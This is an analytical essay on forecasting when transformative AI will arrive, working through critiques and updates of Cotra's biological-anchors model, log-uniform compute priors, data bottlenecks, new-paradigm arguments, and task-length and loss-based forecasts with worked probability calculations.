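In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that most of the critique doesn't apply to Cotra's report. The report estimates when one brute-force route to TAI will become affordable, without assuming that developers will build TAI with today's methods. By then, somebody may have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive. Karnofsky agreed that 10^43 operations is a poor median for the requirement, but he couldn't see how the figure was irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

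He also took the comparison with energy seriously. He would be interested in an energy anchor if AI performance had risen steadily with the power AIs put to use, if AIs had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if their power use were approaching the brain's just as they began to succeed at vision and speech. He thinks computation roughly meets the equivalent conditions. This is a good answer, but it defends the anchors with the track record of neural networks, and that record could have supported a compute-based forecast without any biology.

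Yudkowsky had already argued that an estimate of the compute one method needs is an upper bound only if that method works. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the ability people then imagined GPT-4 would have. Karnofsky thought that something close to GPT would probably work with decades of further innovation. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, although developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky's guess left out. Astral Codex Ten judges that most of Cotra's assumptions that her contemporaries challenged have held up.

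Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent also points out that he is being inconsistent, because he has no grounds for calling Cotra's estimate predictably too high if it isn't an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair and separates two claims. He argues that the biological method provides very little information about dates, and he holds a separate view that AGI will come sooner.

For forecasters who insist on biology, he suggests tracking how new knowledge lowers the compute requirement from the evolution anchor toward the brain anchor. In 1960, the known route to AGI that needed the least computation might have been to rerun evolution on an unlimited computer, at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, lowered that by about ten OOMs, and he expects later discoveries to bring it closer to the computation of one brain. Ten OOMs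 over sixty years is a halving every 1.8 years, which is close to Cotra's rate. Unlike Cotra, he expects progress to come in jumps, and nobody can predict when the next one will happen.

He was also suspicious of the date itself. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that several people who used the same report arrived at fifteen or less. A trend line through past forecasts would also have predicted a later date than 2050. The variety of answers shows that the report does not lead automatically to thirty years, but it also shows how much the result depends on the inputs each reader prefers.

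That freedom allows very different conversion fractions (the probability of TAI by 2036 divided by the probability by 2060). In his earlier essay on bounding, Karnofsky gave TAI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates as high as 50% for 2036, and with anything from 25% to 75% for 2060. Estimates of 10% by 2036 and 75% by 2060 give a conversion fraction of 13%, while estimates of 40% and 50% give 80%. Soft bounds can show that TAI is likely this century but leave largely open how the probability is distributed before 2060.

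### Data and training environments

A commenter called greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language models, raised an objection that Karnofsky considered stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. Developers were lucky with GPT-3, greghb argued, because people had already written an enormous amount of text for it to predict. If text doesn't contain enough information to teach the abilities that matter, extra compute won't help, and nobody knows what data or simulated environments would be enough.

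Kokotajlo replied that companies can mostly buy the data they need. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build environments. People also become generally intelligent on a modest amount of experience, which shows that huge datasets aren't strictly necessary. Cotra had already assigned a 10% probability to no amount of compute being enough with 2020 ideas, and Kokotajlo read about half of that as covering a severe shortage of data.

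greghb thinks the claim about buying data suffers from selection bias. Companies have built datasets for tasks such as translation because datasets for those tasks are easy to build. Evolution has also prepared an infant's brain before birth, whereas Cotra's calculation assumes something like a transformer, which couldn't do much with one lifetime of experience. Researchers also couldn't tell whether their data was good enough. Physics textbooks print the answers to exercises at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict those pages better, but greghb doubted that GPT-3 had learned any physics. Two experiments that linked prediction error to conversation quality relied on 8 and 24 data points.

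Karnofsky sided with greghb on most of the specific disagreements but kept his overall estimates. He argued that compute was still an important bottleneck, and that if data became the main one, companies would turn their attention to it. They could record researchers at work, design products that collect data, or let AIs compete with one another in fairly simple environments. His main reason was that several decades is a very long time. This is persuasive for 2060 but helps little with 2030, because he had said himself that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, even with plenty of compute.

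Since 2024, developers have tested the issue on a large scale by training models with reinforcement learning in environments where a computer can check the answer. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown faster since then, and models have mastered FrontierMath. This suggests that Kokotajlo was right about mathematics and programming, where money buys useful environments. But answers are also easiest to check in those fields, as greghb's point about selection would predict. To teach a model to run a restaurant, developers would need detailed records from people who have run one, or a realistic simulation of customers, staff and suppliers.

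How much missing data matters depends on the definition of TAI. Automating research might be enough to meet Karnofsky's definition, and he thought science and engineering were particularly suitable for learning from digital records. Epoch AI's economic definition requires AI to be useful across much more of the economy, so missing data could more easily cause delays.

A bottleneck of this kind lowers the conversion fraction. On the slowing path described earlier, effective compute grows by four OOMs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and by 0.3 OOMs a year afterwards, for a total of 8.5 OOMs by the end of 2045. The flat prior therefore gives a fraction of 4/8.5, or 47%. If TAI also needs data that has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045, whatever the compute requirement, both chances of TAI fall. At 5% per OOM, the chance by 2030 falls from 20% to 10%, but the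 chance by 2045 falls only from 42.5% to 38%, which lowers the fraction to 26%.

### A method that needs far less compute

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks most forecasters are extrapolating the wrong technology. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become AGI, and that a different kind of learning algorithm will reach it with a thousandth of the training compute used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22, less than GPT-3 used. Ten H100s, each running at its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training, could do that much computation in about 23 days.

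His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units that learn almost from scratch. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for it fit in the genome. Humans invented farming and built rockets with the same unmodified design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities.

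If such an algorithm exists, why has nobody found it? Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for many years. But he points out that they were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians had to work hard to find many proofs that look elegant in hindsight. He expects language models to help find the algorithm only in the way search engines and programming libraries do.

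In Byrnes's view, the date of transformative AI depends only on when someone discovers the right algorithm, not on the growth of compute. He thinks no amount of compute will be enough with language models, but that the largest training runs before 2020 already used more than the right algorithm would need. That requirement is below the range the log-uniform prior covers. In 2025 he put the discovery at "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If "probably" means an 80% chance spread evenly over those twenty years, with 10% on either side, the chance is about 12% by the end of 2030 and 72% by the end of 2045, which gives a conversion fraction of 17%.

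The first reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that compute would still matter, because people usually get a poor version of a technology working before a good one. An early version of the new method might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. That is about 10^27 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Developers with larger clusters can succeed with cruder versions, and therefore sooner. If the new method became ten times as efficient every two years, a developer with ten times its rivals' compute would reach that level two years before them.

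The reply also uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero to estimate that reaching strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching skilled human play. Byrnes expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, and perhaps in a single training run. The Go example makes a single run look unlikely and suggests that compute would still affect the pace after the discovery.

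Other readers doubted that a new method would arrive soon. They argued that neuroscience is an old field, and that if language models stall, their success so far is no sign that the missing idea is close. One reply is that computation on the scale of a human lifetime has only recently become cheap. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about ten years of a brain's activity at 10^15 FLOP per second, costs roughly $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years. A budget of $100 million would then buy more than 3,000 such runs, up from 500 now. The person who made this argument thought that on its own it could support at most a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and put the chance at about 20% if progress with language models stalled.

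The low price is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI could already afford a run of this size in 2020, when it spent about $4.6 million on GPT-3. Since then, more people have become able to afford one, and they can try new things more often. This makes discovery more likely if the main obstacle is too few experiments, but does little if nobody knows which experiments to run.

Compute for cheap experiments also grows differently from compute for the largest training runs. A laboratory with a fixed budget gains compute only as prices fall, at about 0.17 OOMs a year. If that rate holds, by the end of 2030 the laboratory will have gained 21% (4/19) of the OOMs it will gain by 2045, the same fraction as for an even spread over time.

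Adding such a route to a forecast raises the probabilities of AGI by 2030 and by 2045 much more than it changes the first as a fraction of the second. Suppose a new method has a constant yearly chance of producing AGI that adds up to 20% over ten years. It then has a 9% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2045. On the slowing path, the flat prior alone gives 20% and 42.5%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% by 2030 and 62% by 2045, so the fraction falls only from 47% to 43%.

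### How long a new idea takes

The chance of a breakthrough need not be constant over time. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates it with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the latest major advance came T years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is

t/(T + t).

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to sixteen years ago, which gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within about five years. Even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take the next few years seriously.

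The result depends heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list includes the 2024 advance of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If that is treated as the latest major advance, the rule gives a 60% chance of another within three years. His list also has a gap of more than forty years, between early multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. He expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests because the field has grown so much, but that growth is partly a result of the success of language models.

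Under this rule, a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer has a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 68% chance by the end of 2045. The conversion fraction is 45%, close to the 47% for compute. It is far above the 21% for an even spread over time because the yearly chance of a breakthrough falls as the wait gets longer. The fraction stays the same if only half of such breakthroughs would lead to AGI, provided that AGI follows quickly from that half.

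The fraction depends heavily on how long it takes to get from the breakthrough to AGI. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, and developers now have the data centres. If developers still needed two years, the breakthrough would have to arrive by the end of 2028 to produce AGI by the end of 2030, and the fraction would fall from 45% to 28%.

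Alexander also doubts that companies will adopt a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had, and then continued progress from about the same point. On this view, the compute trend is useful even to someone who doubts that language models will reach AGI. The argument requires one of the existing alternatives to work, and neither Byrnes's critics nor his supporters can know that yet.

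### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

Forecasts usually add up all the operations used to train a model, but developers now divide those operations between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which improve a model in very different ways. Training compute also excludes inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it, even though a model that spends longer reasoning can solve harder problems.

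In 2024, OpenAI published results for its reasoning model o1 on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Additional reinforcement learning also helped, but each tenfold increase raised the score only half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. These rates come from one exam and can't continue for long, because scores are capped at 100%, but they show why a tenfold increase in one kind of compute isn't equivalent to a tenfold increase in another.

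Total training compute can therefore grow little even when the way it is used changes a lot. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining and grows until the two are equal, while pretraining stays the same. Reinforcement learning compute grows by two OOMs, but the total only doubles, a rise of 0.3 OOMs. At 5% per OOM, the flat prior assigns the whole change a 1.5% chance of producing TAI. A forecaster can correct for this by treating the extra gain as algorithmic progress, but developers can make such a shift only once, because when reinforcement learning already uses half of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total.

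By one rough estimate, reinforcement learning has room to grow about tenfold before it matches pretraining. If developers use up that room before 2030 and this adds the equivalent of one more OOM, the slowing path covers five of 9.5 OOMs by then, and the conversion fraction rises from 47% to 53%. If they have already used most of it, forecasters who extrapolate the recent pace of improvement will overestimate how much effective compute will grow over the next few years.

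Inference raises a different problem, because the training requirement depends on how much can be spent on each use of the model. Suppose a company spends $1 million on reinforcement learning and $1 on each task. On the o1 slopes, it could get the same improvement by spending $10 billion on reinforcement learning or $100 on each task. The extra inference is cheaper for up to about 100 million tasks. A company that wants to show once that AI can do some piece of research will therefore pay for inference, but getting AI to do much of the world's work will take the larger training run or a better algorithm.

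The training requirement is lower if transformative AI is defined by what it can do than if it is defined by its economic effects. Measurements of progress are also harder to interpret, since AI may complete longer tasks partly because developers spend more on each attempt, which makes it hard to tell how much its training has improved. A forecaster who estimates a compute requirement from such measurements should state the inference budget and the reference year for algorithms.

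### How much weight time can carry

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2045. Part of that 50% comes from routes that depend only on time, and it is spread evenly over the years. The rest comes from the flat prior over compute. The table compares the resulting chance of AGI by the end of 2030 on the slowing path and on the steady path, where effective compute keeps growing by one OOM a year.

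| Share of the 2045 probability that depends on time | By 2030, slowing path | By 2030, steady path | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 10.5% | 13.0 |
| 25% | 20.3% | 10.5% | 9.8 |
| 50% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 6.5 |
| 75% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 1.3 |

These two very different paths give answers within three or four points of each other only when the time-based share reaches about three-quarters. But once about half of the late probability depends on time, how the chance of a breakthrough changes from year to year already matters as much as how fast compute grows. If the time-based part follows Lindy's Law with no delay, instead of an even spread, the chance by 2030 is six points higher at a 50% share and nine points higher at 75%.

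For Byrnes, the time-based share is close to 100%, so the compute path is almost irrelevant. One of his critics gives a 65% chance that language models will have been the main route if AGI arrives before 2035, and can't imagine going below 30% or above 90%. That leaves 35% for other routes, but these don't all depend on time alone, because a new method might first work on a very large cluster, or AI systems doing research on those clusters might discover it. Sarma and colleagues still count compute trends and scaling laws among the inputs with predictive value. A time-based share of a quarter to a third is easier to defend than either extreme, and on the slowing compute path it lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from about 24% to about 20%.

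## How these priors look after six years of scaling

Training runs have grown a few thousandfold since OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and algorithms have also improved a great deal. Someone who adopted the log-uniform prior that year, with bounds of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, can now calculate how much of the range this growth has covered and what the prior implies for the next order of magnitude (OOM). The results depend on how they count OOMs and what they mean by TAI.

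### How many orders of magnitude

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Bhatia's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about twice as high, at nearly 10^27. Developers have therefore covered between 3.7 and 4 OOMs of the prior's range. (GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth since then is closer to 3.5 OOMs.) The prior put 20% of its probability on the first four OOMs. If TAI has not arrived, all of the probability now falls on the remaining sixteen, and the chance that the next OOM is enough rises from 5% to 1/16, or 6.25%.

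This count leaves out algorithmic efficiency gains since 2020, which cover more of the range because the prior was about the compute that would suffice with 2020 algorithms. Over six years, these gains add 2.9 OOMs if efficiency improves threefold a year, 4.7 if sixfold and 6 if tenfold. Those rates span most of the published estimates.

| What counts | OOMs covered | Probability used up | Chance for the next OOM | Same, with 10% above 10^43 |
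|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute only | 4 | 20% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| With algorithms at 3× a year | 6.9 | 34% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| With algorithms at 6× a year | 8.7 | 43% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| With algorithms at 10× a year | 10 | 50% | 10% | 8.2% |

To account for better algorithms, the lower rows reduce every compute requirement in the range by the same factor, including the requirement for rerunning evolution. But better methods for training language models don't obviously reduce the compute needed to simulate the evolution of worms. A forecaster starting in 2026, knowing only that 10^27 FLOP is too little with today's algorithms and that 10^43 would be enough, gets 6.25% per OOM again. So the probabilities of two people who both claim ignorance can differ by more than half because one of them adopted the prior six years earlier.

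Counting only physical compute has a worse problem, because it ignores algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, because algorithmic progress now drives most of the gains. A prior over physical compute would give that developer no chance of building TAI, however good its models became, because larger runs have already failed to produce it.

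The largest Claude models may be exceptions. In a comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would be only 0.2 OOMs above GPT-6 Astra. He credits new training methods from 2026 with roughly a threefold gain, or 0.5 OOMs.

Effective compute is the better unit, but nobody can measure it precisely over six years, because the gain from an innovation can depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of an innovation that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. This innovation would add 0.04 OOMs of effective compute at the smaller scale and 0.6 at the larger.

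Six years without TAI are only weak evidence against the log-uniform prior relative to its rivals. If developers have covered ten effective OOMs, the chance of no TAI by now was 50% under the log-uniform prior and about 65% under Cotra's distribution. The second figure is an interpolation between the 8% probability she put below 10^29 FLOP and the 50% she put below 10^35. Someone who started with equal confidence in both would now favour Cotra's by only 57% to 43%. On physical compute, the chance of no TAI was 80% under the log-uniform prior and 87% under the version of Davidson's prior that uses evolution, so the evidence is even weaker.

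### Whether TAI has arrived

Under Epoch AI's economic definition, TAI arrives in a year when world output or energy use is 30% above its previous peak. That has not happened. On the figures given earlier, AI capital spending is about 1% of world output, and revenue from frontier AI is about 0.1%. Even if all the capital spending were a net addition to output, it would be only about a thirtieth of the required increase.

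Definitions based on what AI can do are closer to being met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they had saturated the benchmark. But AI systems still struggle with ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models could not yet automate the organisation. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research either.

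These results are evidence that AI doesn't yet meet Karnofsky's definition by replacing scientists or most other workers. They don't establish what the strongest unreleased systems can do. 机器之心 reports that a November 2026 model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for the company's best released model.

Looser definitions of AGI are arguably satisfied already. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that ten or twenty years ago people would have called a program that could write poetry, parse documents and write code AGI. The reply was that everyone had expected AGI to be more exciting than language models, so they changed the term to mean at least human level. Anyone who keeps the older meaning can conclude that AGI required less than 10^27 FLOP of training compute, and no longer needs a hazard rate to forecast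 its arrival.

Under the economic definition, if the economy takes ten years to transform after the necessary AI is trained, the absence of a transformed economy in 2026 shows only that 2016 levels of compute were insufficient. The largest training runs then used less than 10^23 FLOP, so this doesn't rule out any of the prior's range. With algorithms improving threefold a year, developers have since covered 6.9 OOMs, and the flat prior gives a 34% chance that they have already trained a sufficient model and the economy hasn't caught up.

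If transformative AI would take three years to show up in the economy, the economy's current state rules out about four effective OOMs, up to roughly GPT-4 and the algorithms of 2023. The next 2.9 are still undecided, and there is an 18% chance (2.9/16) that one of them was enough. Tests such as Epoch AI's suggest that both figures are too high, but the prior leaves out evidence about what AI can do.

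In the scenario Scott Alexander considers most likely in *My AI Opinions*, different definitions of transformative AI are met years apart. He expects AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, and GDP rising almost vertically between then and the early 2040s. A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 could be scored right or wrong depending on which of these events defined it.

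### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

In February 2026, Alexander reviewed Cotra's 2020 forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to find out why a model with mostly good assumptions had produced a date he now considers about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the inputs of Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data and companies' plans for the next few years. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's forecast.

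Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close to Epoch AI's figures. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one in estimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

Cotra's inputs, which include 1.4-fold growth in spending and 1.3-fold growth in computation per dollar, multiply to about 2.4-fold growth in effective compute a year. (Alexander gives 3.6, but that is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute.) Epoch AI's inputs multiply to 10.7-fold. A rough calculation shows how each assumption affects the date when effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP, about Cotra's median requirement, assuming steady growth from 10^23 in 2020.

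| Inputs | Growth per year | Year of reaching 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4× | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with the ImageNet result unadjusted | 3.1× | 2045 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms at 3× a year | 5.5× | 2036 |
| All of Epoch AI's | 10.7× | 2032 |

When Crox reran Davidson's more detailed model with Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on ImageNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had a transformative task to optimise for. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more left to improve.

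One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed the conclusion in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if this one had been right. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, though she attributed it mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because the study she used was the only proper one available, and that rounding its result the other way would still have given a date that was much too late. The table supports his point about rounding, since the unadjusted rate only brings the date forward to 2045. But her 2022 revision shortened the forecast without a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, so other defensible choices could have produced an earlier date in 2020.

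Alexander also credits Cotra with predicting the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly, but two errors in opposite directions probably helped. She expected a billion-dollar run, while Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions. She also underestimated computation per dollar nearly tenfold. Her later estimate for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so the original must have been about 4 × 10^17. At that rate, a billion dollars would have bought about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26.

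A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a deeper problem, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given much the same number twenty years earlier or later.

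Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress makes the arbitrary choice of reference year matter far more. Suppose somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000 and labelled the answer as the requirement with 2000 algorithms. If algorithms then improved by 30% a year, the requirement in 2020 would be 2.3 OOMs lower than Cotra's. If they improved threefold a year, it would be 9.5 OOMs lower. It's therefore hard to take much comfort from a corrected model that happens to give a date near 2030.

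*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that much of the recent progress came from models that spend more computation on each answer, the sort of change Yudkowsky had expected to disrupt the forecast. It cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, only a little over twice GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had grown about a hundredfold. A commenter replied that this route quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people and gave a one-time gain of perhaps two years of progress. Alexander sees a single change of pace around 2024, which he considers too small to upset a forecast that spans twelve OOMs, though it is large enough to upset a forecast for the next two or three years.

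### The superforecasters' version

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median forecasts of costs and algorithms into Cotra's model and kept the model's original distribution for the compute requirement. This moved the model's median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2090.

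The table converts their halving and doubling times into yearly growth.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Growth in that cost | 1.4× from 2025 | 1.09× | 3.5× |
| Growth in computation per dollar | 1.3× | 1.18× | 1.49× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5× | About 3× |

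The superforecasters' estimates were too low on every line. They made their forecasts after Cotra and for an earlier date, yet actual training costs had passed their 2024 figure by 2023. Part of the hardware gap arose because the question asked about retail prices, and large companies pay less. But some participants used outdated base rates and so predicted future prices above those at the time. Others applied a modest multiplier to the then-current cost of a training run. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, though they were answering a narrower question about ImageNet.

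The growth rates are averages over decades (to 2050 for costs and prices), so slow change in the 2030s could still make some of them look better, but it would hardly make the forecasts for the 2020s more accurate.

The disagreement barely changes the conversion fraction, the share of the probability of TAI by 2050 that falls before 2030. Cotra's inputs give a fraction of 17%. The superforecasters' inputs give TAI a 3% chance by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2050, a fraction of 15%. Their most aggressive inputs give 19% and their most conservative 14%. Slower growth lowers the probability of TAI by both dates, and the steep lower end of Cotra's distribution still determines the ratio between them.

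The superforecasters themselves didn't believe the model. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%, was 3.75%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. Their survey answers were also inconsistent, because they gave only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Experts in the tournament were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

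### Forecasting from the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on what AI systems can already do instead of on the anchors. Its model, published around the turn of 2026, extrapolates METR's measure of task length to estimate when the automated coder described earlier will arrive. In the first quarterly update, in April 2026, new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

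Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to four after METR improved its measure and tested newer models. He also lowered the length of the tasks that an automated coder must complete with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

*My picture of the present in AI* puts the best public models of the time at a bit over an hour at that reliability. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eleven doublings, or 44 months at the new pace. Reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier than this simple trend implies because its model also includes AI speeding up research. As further support, the project cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, which reached $2.5 billion a year within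 nine months of release.

This model still includes a prior over compute, but a much narrower one. Effective compute still grows toward a requirement, but that requirement is now derived from a judgement about the length of tasks AI must be able to do. On the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, each OOM of effective compute multiplies task length by 2.8, so Kokotajlo's change from three years to one lowers the requirement by about one OOM. Someone who thinks the required task length is between a month and ten years of human work is uncertain over a factor of 120 in task length. That corresponds to less than five OOMs of compute, compared with sixteen, or at least ten, for the log-uniform prior.

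Alexander mostly defers to the project's dates but prefers Lifland's later ones. One reason he gives in *My AI Opinions* is that he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that compute shortages won't slow algorithmic progress. So the old dispute about compute continues within the new model, but it is now about how compute affects the path to transformative AI.

METR is also finding these abilities harder to measure as they grow, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirm in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Extrapolating from an hour to a year was already a long step, and the most recent points on the curve are now the least certain.

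One possible replacement is pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and argued that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

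Loss misses much of the difference in ability between OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. The Direct Approach's upper bound on the compute needed for TAI is based on how much pretraining would make a model's text indistinguishable from a scientist's. If reinforcement learning can add this much ability with hardly any change in loss, the bound still holds but may be far above what TAI needs.

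### What evidence does to a prior for ignorance

Anyone who has used a 2026 model has evidence that the log-uniform prior leaves out. They can still start from that prior, but they then have to estimate how much more likely today's abilities would be if the compute requirement were close than if it were far away.

Suppose sixteen OOMs remain, and developers will cover four by the end of 2030 and 8.5 by the end of 2045, as on the slowing path described earlier. The flat prior gives TAI a 25% chance by 2030 and 53% by 2045. Now suppose that AI's present abilities are three times as likely if the requirement lies within the next four OOMs as if it lies beyond them. Each of the first four OOMs then gets three times the weight of each later one, so the first four together weigh as much as the other twelve. The chance of TAI rises to 50% by 2030 and 69% by 2045, and the conversion fraction rises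 from 47% to 73%.

Measured in physical compute, the failure to reach transformative AI since 2020 raised the probability of reaching it within the next four orders of magnitude (OOMs) only from 20% to 25%. A moderately strong update on what AI can do changes that probability by five times as much.

Under an economic definition, the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. AI has mastered FrontierMath without any sign of a 30% jump in world output, which suggests that an inability to do hard mathematics was not what kept AI from transforming the economy. If the present combination of strong abilities and small economic effects is half as likely when the requirement is near as when it is far, the first four OOMs count as two. The chance by 2030 then falls to 14%, the chance by 2045 to 46%, and the fraction to 31%.

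Both multipliers depend on a view of what AI still lacks, not on the prior, and forecasters can test such views well before 2045. Repeating tests like Epoch AI's on each new model would show whether rising benchmark scores lead to AI doing whole jobs. If they do, the higher multiplier becomes easier to defend, even for an economic definition. If scores keep rising but the models still can't do the jobs, a forecaster should move probability towards later OOMs, even if compute grows as expected.
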